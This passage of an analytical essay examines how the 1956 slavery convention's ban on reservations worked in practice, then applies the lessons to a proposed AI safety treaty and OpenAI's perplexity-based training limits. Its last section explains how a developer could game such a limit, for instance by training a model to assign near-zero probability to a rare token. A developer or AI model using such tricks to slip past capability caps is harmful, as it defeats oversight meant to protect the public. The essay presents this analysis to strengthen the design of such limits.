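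Article 9's ban on reservations explains the difference much better than the idea that the Soviet Union had little to fear from a lawsuit about slavery, which its delegate said did not exist there. The Soviet Union can hardly have expected many lawsuits about women's right to vote either, yet it reserved against the Court in the treaty on that subject.

Other governments did the same. In 1966 the Netherlands objected to reservations to Article IX of the Genocide Convention by Albania, Algeria, Bulgaria, Byelorussia, Hungary, India, Morocco, Poland, Romania, the Soviet Union and Ukraine. All eleven had by then joined the 1956 Convention and accepted its clause on the Court's jurisdiction without reservation. Algeria acceded to both treaties on 31 October 1963 and refused the Court's jurisdiction only under the Genocide Convention.

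How much was that acceptance worth? No state appears ever to have brought a case under Article 10. The equivalent clause in the Genocide Convention has been the basis of several major cases, and a reservation to it can decide one. In 2006 the Court held that it could not hear the Democratic Republic of the Congo's genocide claim against Rwanda, because Rwanda had made a reservation to Article IX. Eight months later Rwanda joined the 1956 Convention, where it had no such option. (It withdrew its reservation to the Genocide Convention in 2008.)

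The ban gave every party the right to sue any other party at the International Court of Justice, including states that refuse the Court's jurisdiction in other treaties, but no party seems to have used it. A government gains little by suing on behalf of another country's bonded labourers, and a breach of Article 1 is hard to prove because it requires states to abolish such practices "progressively". The threat of a case may have influenced some government privately, but there is no evidence that it did.

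### The exception for colonial territories

The ban on reservations did not prevent opt-outs, meaning any way for a party to escape a duty while remaining in the treaty. The Convention itself contained one in Article 12, which dealt with colonial and other dependent territories.

The British draft let each state choose which of its territories to bring in, and when. Ecuador, Egypt and Yugoslavia proposed that the Convention apply to colonies and ruling states alike. Their supporters, including the Soviet delegate, argued that the practices were most likely to exist in the colonies. Those who favored letting states choose replied that some ruling states faced serious constitutional difficulties, and that a flexible clause would make it easier to extend the Convention to their territories. The committee split 5–5 on both the three-state proposal and the British text, so both failed.

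Turkey then offered a compromise modelled on a 1953 opium treaty. The Convention would apply to all of a party's territories, except where constitutional law or practice required a territory's prior consent. In that case the party would have to seek the territory's consent and notify the Secretary-General once it was given. The committee adopted the compromise by 4 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions, at the meeting where it also forbade reservations.

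The British draft left a territory out unless the ruling state chose to include it, whereas the Turkish one required that state either to include the territory or to ask for its consent. The Soviet delegate saw no substantial difference between the two. The Geneva conference tightened the rule further by giving the ruling state twelve months from signature to seek consent, where the committee had written "within the shortest period possible", and by requiring it to report any refusals. Parties could also no longer exempt a territory from particular articles, as they could under the 1926 Convention. But a territory whose consent was necessary could stay outside the whole treaty by withholding it.

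Britain used the consent procedure widely, and for most of its territories the clause meant a delay of a few months. Dodds-Parker told the Commons (Hansard, 1956) that the government had asked, or would shortly ask, every territory for its consent, and that this would not delay Britain's own ratification. When Britain ratified in April 1957, it included only the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man. On 6 September, one day before the twelve months ran out, it added about forty more territories, among them Aden, Kenya, Hong Kong and the sheikhdoms of the Persian Gulf. It also included the Bahamas, one of the colonies that James Johnson had suspected the government of shielding from investigation. Dominica, Tonga, Kuwait, Uganda, and Trinidad and Tobago followed in October and November, after the deadline.

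Portugal's position was less clear. It ratified in August 1959, and the depositary's record shows no declaration about Angola or Mozambique. Portuguese law then called them overseas provinces, so Portugal could have argued that its ratification already covered them, but the record does not settle the point. Portugal notified the Secretary-General about Macao only in April 1999, eight months before handing it to China. Belgium avoided the question by ratifying in December 1962, after the Congo, Rwanda and Burundi had become independent.

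Article 12 also later increased the number of parties. Eighteen former British territories and Suriname, a former Dutch one, became parties by succession, taking over at independence the obligations their ruler had accepted for them. Eight successor states of Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia also became parties by succession. The membership of these 27 states, out of 124 parties, is poor evidence of how states react to a ban on reservations, because they were continuing existing obligations rather than deciding whether to join a new treaty.

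### Whether the ban kept states out

Membership grew slowly. Of the present parties, 30 had joined by the end of 1959, 72 by the end of 1969 and 101 by the end of 1989. The UN Commission on Human Rights' *Status of the Conventions* (1995) counts 114 parties at the end of 1994. Its *Status of the Conventions* (2006) counts 119 in May 2006, and five more have joined since then.

In April 1962, five years after the Convention entered into force, 68 of the UN's 104 members were still not parties to it. The government listed them in an answer recorded in Hansard (1962), but declined to explain why other governments had not joined. France, whose delegate had proposed the ban, was among them and did not ratify until May 1964.

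The same answer lists the UN members that had not joined the 1926 Slavery Convention, which permits reservations. About forty states appear on both lists. The ban is unlikely to have kept these states out of the 1956 convention, since they had not joined the 1926 one either.

This group included Saudi Arabia and Mauritania. Saudi Arabia abolished slavery in 1962 and joined both conventions on the same day in July 1973. Mauritania abolished it in 1981 and joined both on the same day in June 1986. Either could have joined the 1926 Convention earlier and tried to reserve against whatever conflicted with its laws, but both waited until they had changed those laws. They probably objected to the duties, or to the scrutiny that might come with them, rather than to Article 9.

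The ban is more likely to have mattered to states that had accepted the 1926 Convention but hesitated over its successor. In 1962 these included Belgium, Burma, Canada, France, South Africa and the United States. Canada and the United States had been unenthusiastic about the draft, but Canada ratified in January 1963 and the United States acceded in December 1967, so the ban at most delayed them. South Africa and Burma, now Myanmar, have never joined, and neither have Japan, Indonesia, Thailand, Kenya or Colombia. None of these states is known to have given Article 9 as a reason, but governments seldom explain why they have not joined a treaty, so this is weak evidence that the ban did not deter them.

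The membership totals do not suggest that the ban deterred many states either. The 1956 Convention has 124 parties, 25 more than the 1926 Convention in its amended form. The Genocide Convention, which has no clause on reservations, has about 150, but it differs from the 1956 Convention in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the ban.

A simpler explanation for the wide membership and the clean record is that most of the Convention gave governments little to reserve against. The gradual timetable in Article 1 already gave a state with a law on bonded labour much of the leeway a reservation would have, and the article on marriage ages was worded so loosely that states didn't need one.

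States do make reservations to firmer duties on the same subjects when a treaty lets them. The 1979 convention on discrimination against women requires parties to ensure equal rights in marriage, including free choice of a spouse, and many governments have made reservations to that article. Had the 1956 Convention required parties to end servile marriage by a fixed date, states would have found Article 9's ban on reservations much harder to accept, and some of the 124 parties might not have joined.

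Article 10 imposed a firm duty that a sizeable group of states routinely refused in other treaties, and the ban on reservations in Article 9 made them accept it. For the rest of the treaty, it is impossible to tell which states gave up a reservation because of the ban and which never wanted one.

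## How parties fell short without making reservations

The 1956 Convention allowed no reservations, so every duty in it applied to each party from the day it joined. Several parties then took decades to pass the laws it requires, or passed them but rarely used them.

Five parties show how states fell short of the convention without making reservations. In Mauritania and Niger, some people inherit the status of slave from their mothers. In India, Pakistan and Nepal, landowners, brick-kiln operators and moneylenders have held workers in debt bondage. These five are among the hardest cases and aren't typical of the other 119 parties.

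### Five parties compared

The joining dates below come from the Dutch Treaty Database's *Supplementary Convention on the Abolition of Slavery*, which records no reservation by any of the five.

| Party | Joined | First criminal law aimed at the practice | Gap in years | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | March 1958 | 1992, bonded labour | 34 | 2 to 5 years in prison, or a fine |
| India | June 1960 | 1976, bonded labour | 16 | Up to 3 years in prison |
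| Nepal | January 1963 | 2002, *kamaiya* bonded labour | 39 | A fine |
| Niger | July 1963 | 2003, slavery | 40 | 10 to 30 years in prison |
| Mauritania | June 1986 | 2007, slavery | 21 | 5 to 10 years in prison, raised to 10 to 20 in 2015 |

Older penal codes in South Asia already punished slave-dealing and some kinds of forced labour. The gaps therefore show only how long each government took after joining to pass a criminal law specifically against the form of bondage found in its country.

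India acted soonest. Its 1950 constitution had already prohibited forced labour, and the Bonded Labour System (Abolition) Act of 1976 freed bonded labourers, cancelled their debts and made district officials responsible for finding them. Officials released roughly 300,000 people in the Act's first four decades. In 2016 the labour ministry set a target to rehabilitate 18.4 million by 2030. If that target was close to the number of people still in bondage, officials had released fewer than 2% of bonded labourers.

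Pakistan's law followed a case about brick kilns, which began in 1988 when a kiln worker, Darshan Masih, sent the chief justice a telegram asking for help. Parliament passed its own Bonded Labour System (Abolition) Act in 1992. Convictions under it have been rare. A constitutional amendment in 2010 moved labour law to the provinces, which then adopted their own versions of the act.

In Nepal, the *kamaiya* system bound families in the western lowlands to landlords through inherited debts. The government declared these families free and cancelled their debts in July 2000, and a 2002 Act made this law. Landlords evicted many of the freed families, who then waited years for land the government had promised them.

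Niger has the heaviest penalties of the five, but they did little to help Hadijatou Mani. Her first owner sold her in 1996, when she was twelve, to a man who kept her for nine years as a domestic and sexual slave. In 2005, two years after slavery became a crime, he gave her a certificate of liberation and then insisted she was his wife. A local court found there had been no marriage. A higher court reversed this, holding that by custom a freed slave woman became her master's wife. By then Mani had married someone else, and a criminal court sentenced her to six months in prison for bigamy.

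Mani took Niger to the Community Court of the Economic Community of West African States, where individuals can sue directly. In *Hadijatou Mani Koraou v. the Republic of Niger*, decided on 27 October 2008, the court used the 1926 definition of slavery, which the 1956 Convention repeats. It held Niger responsible because the country's officials and courts had failed to act, and awarded her 10 million CFA francs, about $20,000. Niger's criminal law was by then adequate on paper, but the judges who heard her case there had treated evidence of slavery as a question about marriage.

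Mauritania's record is the best documented. Tomoya Obokata, an independent expert who reports to the UN Human Rights Council as Special Rapporteur on slavery, visited in 2022. In *Visit to Mauritania*, Obokata (2023) explains that a 1981 order outlawed slavery but defined it vaguely, emphasised compensation for slave owners and did not explicitly make slavery a crime. A 2007 Act did, but it left out serfdom, and victims had to wait for the authorities to bring charges. A 2015 Act covered all the practices in the two slavery conventions, raised the penalty for slavery, set a prison term of 5 to 7 years for debt bondage, and let victims claim damages.

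Few cases followed. A special slavery court opened at Néma on 2 May 2016 and heard its first case two weeks later, according to Lam (2016), of the Mauritanian group SOS-Esclaves. The court convicted two slave owners in that case. When another court imposed a 20-year sentence in March 2018, The Star (2018), a Kenyan newspaper, reported that this was only the third prosecution since 2007. Anti-Slavery International (2020), a campaign group based in London, counted four convictions in the country's history before two more slave owners received sentences of 10 and 15 years in 2020.

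The pace then picked up, but not steadily. The US State Department's *2025 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2025) records nine prosecutions and five convictions for hereditary slavery in one year and none reported in the next. The government closed the courts for six months of the second year to set up a new tribunal, which may explain part of the drop. Older causes included the reported refusal of some police and judges to pursue such cases, and some prosecutors' practice of settling them out of court, which the law forbids. The three earlier anti-slavery courts had mostly heard cases related to slander.

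Mauritania has nevertheless changed a good deal since 1986. Its president told Obokata that denying slavery was the wrong approach, and several ministers agreed. In the year without reported convictions, officials identified 30 victims of hereditary slavery, the first in several years, and the government more than doubled its fund for trafficking victims, to about $456,000.

### How many parties made the practices a crime

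Schwarz and Allain (2021), in *Antislavery in domestic legislation*, tested whether such gaps were common. They collected constitutional, criminal and labour laws from all 193 UN members, drawing more than 4,000 provisions from over 700 statutes. For each practice, they recorded which states had a relevant provision.

Under this yes-or-no score, a state gets credit even for a law that is much narrower than the Convention's definition or that nobody enforces. The score is also generous because Schwarz and Allain assumed that any state with a law against child trafficking had dealt with the Convention's fourth practice, handing over children for exploitation. They may also have missed some laws, since they searched in many languages, sometimes with translation software. They wrote only that states "appear" to lack a provision.

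They found that:

- 94 states had no criminal law against slavery or the slave trade;
- 170 had not criminalised all four of the practices similar to slavery;
- 27 had a specific criminal penalty for debt bondage, 34 for the marriage practices and 8 for serfdom; and
- 64 had a criminal penalty covering at least one of those three practices, including the states that punished practices similar to slavery in general terms.

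These figures include states that were not parties to the 1956 Convention, but they still set a minimum for the parties. Of the 193 UN member states, 123 were parties and 70 were not (Palestine, the 124th party, is not a UN member). Even if all 70 non-parties lacked a criminal law against slavery, at least 24 parties must have lacked one too. By the same reasoning, at least 59 parties must have had no criminal penalty for debt bondage, serfdom or servile marriage.

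The true numbers are probably well above these minimums. Schwarz and Allain found no significant correlation between accepting a treaty duty to prohibit a practice and having a domestic law against it. If parties were as likely as other states to have these laws, about 60 had not made slavery a crime, and about 80 had no criminal penalty for any of the other three practices.

The lack of a correlation does not prove that the Convention had no effect. Slavery itself has almost no comparison group, since 172 states had a similar duty under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The comparison is better for debt bondage, serfdom and servile marriage, which no other global treaty specifically addresses, but it cannot separate the effect of joining from whatever led some states to join. Schwarz and Allain add that ratification may have mattered a great deal in particular countries.

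Human trafficking complicates the case that banning reservations improves compliance. Of the 193 states, 185 had made trafficking a crime, although the main treaty on it dates only from 2000 and allows reservations to its clause on disputes. Outside pressure may explain much of this. The US State Department has graded governments on trafficking every year since 2001, and a government with the lowest grade can lose American aid. Even so, only 8 states appear to have fully matched the treaty's definition of trafficking.

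### Estimates of how many people are enslaved

The newest global estimate is that 49.6 million people were in modern slavery on any given day in 2021, 27.6 million of them in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriages. It comes from *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery*, which the campaign group Walk Free produced with the International Labour Organization and the International Organization for Migration. Campaigners still use the figure, which Anti-Slavery International's *Reporter* (2026) gives as more than 50 million in an issue marking the centenary of the 1926 Convention.

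The estimate of 50 million does not measure the Convention's effect over seventy years. It includes all forced labour, whether or not the worker is in debt bondage, and all forced marriages, whether or not anyone paid for the bride. Nobody produced a comparable count in 1956, so there is no baseline to compare it with, and nobody can observe how many people would be enslaved today if the Convention did not exist.

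Changes over a shorter period don't help measure the Convention's effect either. UN News' *50 million people in modern slavery* (2022), covering the estimate's release, reported that forced labour and forced marriage had both risen significantly in five years. Only one party, Palestine, joined the Convention in that time, so new membership can hardly have affected the trend.

National figures have further problems. The surveys behind the global estimate covered 68 countries for forced labour and 75 for forced marriage, so researchers have to model the rest. Estimates for Mauritania vary widely. An Amnesty International report cited in JusticeInfo's *Mauritania jails 3 for up to 20 years for slavery* put the number of people in slavery there in 2016 at up to 43,000. The American advocacy group iAbolish's *Slavery Report* compares Walk Free's figure of 149,000 for 2023 with a CNN figure of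 340,000 to 680,000 for 2011, and calls this a significant reduction if the older figure was right. Compared with the 2016 figure, 149,000 would be a more than threefold increase.

Ranking countries by their total number of people in modern slavery mostly picks out those with large populations. B360 Nepal's *20 richest countries account for over half of 50m people* reports that India, China, Russia, Indonesia, Turkey and the United States have the six highest totals among Group of 20 countries in Walk Free's 2023 index. All of them except China and Indonesia are parties to the Convention.

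### Who supervised the Convention

The 1956 Convention gave no one the job of checking whether parties kept their promises. This was a step back from the 1930s. Allain records that the League of Nations set up two bodies to give effect to the 1926 Convention: a committee of experts on slavery in 1932 and an advisory committee in 1934, which worked until 1938.

Under Article 8 of the 1956 Slavery Convention, parties send the UN Secretary-General copies of their laws. Britain, which had written the first draft of the Convention, thought this was enough. In July 1957 the MP Arthur Creech Jones asked whether the government would support machinery to supervise the Convention. Ian Harvey, a junior Foreign Office minister, answered that the government did not believe any would be necessary (Hansard, 1957). He said the Secretary-General could suggest more if he saw fit, but needed time to see how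 Article 8 worked.

The UN appointed individual rapporteurs on slavery, but according to Allain, their reports of 1955 and 1966 only compiled what governments and others had told them. A Working Group on Contemporary Forms of Slavery then operated from 1974 to 2006 under a human rights sub-commission. It took up female genital mutilation, honour killings, street children and incest. Few of these issues fall under the slavery conventions, and Allain concludes that the wider language had all but eclipsed the two treaties by the end of the century.

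The group had an agenda item on how states were implementing the conventions. For the group's 1995 session, the UN Commission on Human Rights supplied a note under that item listing the parties and the states that had only signed. The note contained no information about any party's laws or what any government had done, though members may have received other documents.

The Human Rights Council replaced the group with the Special Rapporteur in 2007. This was an improvement because the rapporteur visits countries, meets victims and publishes detailed findings. Rapporteurs went to Mauritania in 2009, 2014 and 2022. But a rapporteur needs a government's invitation for an official visit and cannot order the government to do anything. The post belongs to the Council, not the Convention, so a state faces the same scrutiny whether or not it is a party.

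### Four kinds of failure

Pakistan, India and Nepal could each defend at least part of their long delay by pointing to the gradual timetable in Article 1, so none of them needed a reservation. Article 9's ban on reservations could not shorten the delay, because it preserved the text as drafted, including the word "progressively".

Mauritania's delay in making enslavement a crime was different, because the gradual timetable does not cover that duty. On Obokata's account of the 1981 order, Mauritania seems to have been in breach from its accession in 1986 until 2007. It would have needed a reservation to delay lawfully, and Article 9 forbade reservations. The difference between a lawful exception and a breach matters in court, but no state brought a case against Mauritania.

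**Disputed definitions.** For much of the twentieth century, many governments and lawyers assumed that slavery existed only where the law recognised one person as another's property. On that view, a state ended slavery by repealing the law. International courts have since rejected that view. As Allain explains, they now read "status or condition" in the 1926 definition to cover people whom others control as if they owned them, even where the law recognises no ownership. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights adopted this reading in 2016 in a case about workers on a Brazilian ranch.

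National authorities can narrow the other definitions in the same way. In December 1983, the Indian Supreme Court decided *Bandhua Mukti Morcha v. Union of India*, in which the state of Haryana argued that quarry workers might be forced labourers but were not *bonded* labourers, so the 1976 Act did not cover them. The court rejected the argument. In Niger, the higher court used its theory of customary marriage to classify Mani as a wife rather than a slave.

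Neither argument required a reservation. Article 9's ban might have covered a statement narrowing a definition if a government had sent one to the depositary when it joined. But these disputes arose decades later in domestic courts, where the ban does not apply.

Mauritania after 2007 and Niger after 2003 fell short mainly by **not enforcing their laws**. Obokata said at the end of his 2022 visit that Mauritania had good laws but that some law enforcement authorities were still reluctant to act on them, according to JusticeInfo's *UN envoy says slavery persists in Mauritania despite govt efforts*. It is hard to imagine a government reserving a right not to prosecute, since doing so would embarrass it and it can get the same result by leaving police untrained or letting prosecutors settle cases. A ban on reservations regulates only what states declare when they join, so it doesn't cover a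 prosecutor's decision to drop a case years later.

A government could conceivably have wanted a reservation to Article 8, which required parties to send in their laws, because governments do reserve against supervision in other treaties. Article 9 banned reservations, so Article 8 bound every party. But a government that sent nothing faced no reminder from a treaty committee and no finding against it, so it had little reason to seek a formal exemption. The public record is too thin to count how many parties failed to send their laws, which is itself a weakness of the system. Even perfect reporting would not have shown whether anyone enforced the laws.

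Mauritania ratified anti-slavery conventions without publishing them in its official gazette. In 2014 the Special Rapporteur was still urging it to do so, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of slavery*.

### Whether the ban gave critics a common standard

A defender of Article 9 could still argue that the ban mattered because every party accepted the same text. A campaigner in any of the 124 parties can hold the government to the same definitions, and no government can answer that it never agreed to the relevant article. Schwarz and Allain, in *Tracking the Implementation Gap*, take a similar view of antislavery treaties in general. They think a treaty commitment is not enough to change domestic law, but call the treaties an "authoritative yardstick" and a lever for change.

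Mauritania's 2007 anti-slavery Act left out serfdom. Critics had a clear reason to call this a gap, because the 1956 Convention covers serfdom. The government based its 2014 road map on the Special Rapporteur's recommendations, and the road map led to the 2015 Act, which uses the definitions in the two slavery conventions.

The ban's contribution is harder to establish, because the definition of slavery has authority well beyond the parties. The statute of the International Criminal Court uses substantially the same definition, and courts have applied it under treaties that do not define slavery. Customary international law also requires every state to prohibit slavery, whether or not it has joined a treaty, so a reservation to the 1956 Convention would not have released any state from that duty.

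The case for banning reservations is stronger for debt bondage, serfdom and servile marriage, because the 1956 Convention is the only global treaty that defines them and specifically requires states to end them. Mauritania has made reservations to four other human rights treaties, including those on women's and children's rights, where it considered provisions contrary to sharia. It might well have tried to make a similar reservation on the marriage practices when it joined the Convention in 1986. Because Article 9 bans reservations, campaigners did not have to argue first about whether such a reservation was valid.

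The 1956 Convention gave victims no body to complain to, however, and critics have had their clearest victories in other forums. Mani won in a regional court that accepts complaints from individuals. Said and Yarg Salem, brothers who had escaped slavery in Mauritania, won before an African Union committee that oversees a treaty on children's rights. The committee held a hearing in 2016 and visited Mauritania in 2017. Anti-Slavery International, which supported the case, then pressed the government to carry out the committee's recommendations.

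A common standard also depends on people being free to invoke it. In May 2026 a Mauritanian court sentenced two opposition lawmakers to four years in prison over social media posts. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the posts insulted the president and alleged racial bias. The MFWA (2026), a West African press-freedom group, reported that both lawmakers belong to the Initiative for the Resurgence of the Abolitionist Movement, the country's best-known anti-slavery movement. In August another court sentenced three of the movement's officials to four years each, according to the Mauritanian news site Alakhbar (2026).

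## Choosing which AI commitments must bind every party alike

Article 9 of the 1956 Convention banned reservations to major and minor duties alike. The drafter of an AI safety treaty can ban reservations to only some duties, but must first decide which ones every party has to accept for the treaty to work. Governments have not yet had to decide this, because as of December 2026 no treaty limits how capable the AI models people train may be.

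### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit AI training. Any such limit would have to include the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based. Those two governments have started to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it.

President Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. According to China's list of the results, reproduced in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides agreed to set up a dialogue on AI "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reported that the summit ended without a binding AI agreement and that President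 Trump intended to leave American regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is".

Presidents Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI, but opposed global rules, warning that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

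The closest the United States and China have come to a shared AI commitment concerns weapons. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes what the presidents agreed. He says in one sentence that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first rule is broader, since an AI system that chose to strike a single truck without human involvement would break it but might not break the second. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention the agreement. The Vienna Convention covers only written agreements, so for now neither state has a text to make a reservation to. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unfinished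 business.

People outside government have gone further. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, published a draft international agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation used in training, restrict research leading towards superintelligence, and verify both by tracking AI chips. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, is an appeal rather than a draft treaty. Its signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026, now less than a month away, on uses and behaviours of AI that no one should permit.

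### Three tests

A commitment is central if the treaty would no longer do what its parties joined it for without that commitment. Drafters can use three questions to identify central commitments and judge whether banning reservations to them would achieve anything.

**Would one party's exemption remove the others' reason to comply?** Suppose Arcadia, the hypothetical country with military data centres, joined a treaty that capped training but reserved the right to ignore the cap. Belmark's developers would fall behind by obeying it, and Belmark's government would worry about its security. Bessent expressed a similar concern when he told CNBC that American companies had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reports. An American government that believes this would be unlikely to accept a cap from which China was exempt.

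One test is whether one country's refusal of a commitment would give others a reason to refuse it. This suits treaties that restrain a race between countries, but it would have missed the duty in Article 1 of the 1956 Convention to end debt bondage, since bondage in one country gives no other country a reason to tolerate it. If an AI treaty also protects people from their own governments, the drafter needs another way to identify which of those duties must bind every party.

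Exempting countries that have no frontier developers is risky, because a developer can rent computing power abroad. In November the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules partly because Chinese companies were doing this. A small state with large data centres and an exemption could become the place where developers go to train their models.

**Can a breach be identified from the wording?** Article 1 of the 1956 Convention also fails this test, because Pakistan could defend a 34-year delay by citing the word "progressively".

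One test for each commitment is whether outsiders can check that parties are keeping it. In Mauritania, outsiders had to visit to learn how rarely anyone enforced the anti-slavery laws. Violations would be easier to hide in a data centre than at a brick kiln, because training a dangerous model looks the same from outside as training a harmless one.

A duty that fails on wording or checking may still be central. The drafter then needs to rewrite the duty before protecting it.

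| Duty | Would one exemption undo it? | Is a breach clear from the wording? | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | Yes | Only if the measure is well defined | Only with access to the model, code and data |
| Licence before training | Largely | Yes, if the treaty sets the conditions | Licences, yes; secret training, only with inspectors |
| Incident reporting | No | Only if the treaty defines an incident and sets a deadline | Seldom |
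| Access for inspectors | Yes, if a limit depends on it | Yes | Yes |
| General principles | No | No | No |

A **licence before training** would oblige each party to forbid its developers to train a model above a certain size without government permission. It is easy to check whether a developer has a licence, but a government could license every applicant and still comply in full, so the treaty must specify what a developer has to prove first. With those conditions, the licence achieves much of what a training limit would, and exempting a party does nearly as much damage. Without them, the licence only helps governments know who is training what, and other parties could tolerate an exemption.

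**Incident reporting** is the duty on which the United States and China have come closest to agreeing. If Corvia refuses to report its accidents, Belmark still gains from Dorn's reports, so one exemption does not undo the system. Reciprocity also works well, since a state that reserves against reporting to others loses its right to their reports, which is a real disadvantage. The duty does worse on the other two tests. China's published list does not define an "AI incident", and when a model misbehaves inside a company's own network, perhaps only the company knows. A drafter could allow reservations to this duty and lose little.

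A training limit depends on access for inspectors, even though access looks like a procedural matter. If nobody may enter Arcadia's data centres, the other parties can rely on its acceptance of the limit only as far as they trust Arcadia. A reservation against inspection is therefore in effect a reservation against the limit, and the treaty should settle in advance whether states may make one. The duty to admit inspectors also does well on the other tests, since turning them away at the gate is itself evidence of a breach.

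General principles such as transparency, fairness and human control are poor candidates for a ban on reservations by every criterion. Xi Jinping and OpenAI both want AI to stay under human control, and OpenAI's recent statement on the subject is titled *People must remain in control of the future*. It is hard to name a government that would refuse to sign such a sentence, or a practice that would clearly violate it, so banning reservations to it would require nothing extra of states and achieve nothing.

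A drafter can sometimes turn an empty principle, such as "parties shall promote transparency", into a duty, such as "each party shall require its developers to publish a stated measurement for every model above a stated size". OpenAI voluntarily published a series of such measurements in November, and they led to the proposal that tests a training limit hardest.

### What perplexity measures

Developers build a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Perplexity measures how well it predicts after this stage. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks and rewards good results.

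At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Call the probability it gave to the token that really came next *p*. Over a passage of *N* tokens, the average

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*,

is also called the pretraining loss. Perplexity is the number *e* raised to that power. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and would be as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Lower is better, so a *limit* on capability is a figure that the model may not go below.

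Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity of 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation METR. Cotra and Denain found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

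Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that is a perplexity of about 2, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's remedy of "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One milestone Pachocki suggests is a successor to current monitoring, which relies on reading models' written reasoning.

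OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that the aim of keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, quotes the statement's two principles, which are that there should be "evolving limits" on this relative capability and that developers should have to show their safeguards are sufficient before progressing past each threshold. Downes calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair to the principles taken alone, since "evolving" is as loose as "progressively", but less fair to Pachocki, who gave a number.

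Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, grants that pretraining loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss also reflects efficiency gains that a cap on computation misses. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, so a fixed amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. A METR researcher whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* prefers perplexity to computation for this reason. However, inspectors can estimate computation from the number of chips and the hours they ran, without reading anyone's code.

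### How a developer could meet the limit and miss the point

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's own loss curve, and called loss an excellent research tool with three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists the drawbacks: loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, a developer can change it by altering how it trains the model or formats the test, and a cap would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

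A model's perplexity is easy to change. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test passage makes its perplexity infinite, the worst possible score.

An inspector would notice that, but a milder version might get through. Say the lowest legal score is 0.70 and a developer's model scores 0.65, which makes it too good. The developer trains it to treat one uncommon token as almost impossible, so that each appearance adds 60 to the sum in the formula. If that token makes up one in every thousand tokens in the test, the average rises by 0.06 and the model scores 0.71, which makes it legal with almost no loss of ability.

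A developer could also shift the figure without meaning to cheat. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, so that the logarithms sum to 150 for each, a model that divides it into 150 tokens scores 1.0 and one that divides it into 200 scores 0.75. Only the second would look close to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this problem, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test for all the companies. At present each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their heights.

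Some cases have no obvious answer. Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen if a company stops training its models to predict the next token and instead trains them to predict several at once or fill in gaps. The company might have good technical reasons for the change, but the old measure would no longer mean the same thing. The wording test and the checking test both fail here. An auditor with full access to the company's files would know exactly what it had done and still not know whether it was a breach.

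The gap left by reinforcement learning is larger than any of these. oaoage gives figures from Anthropic's article that set OpenAI's models against a general index of capability, on which higher is better:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

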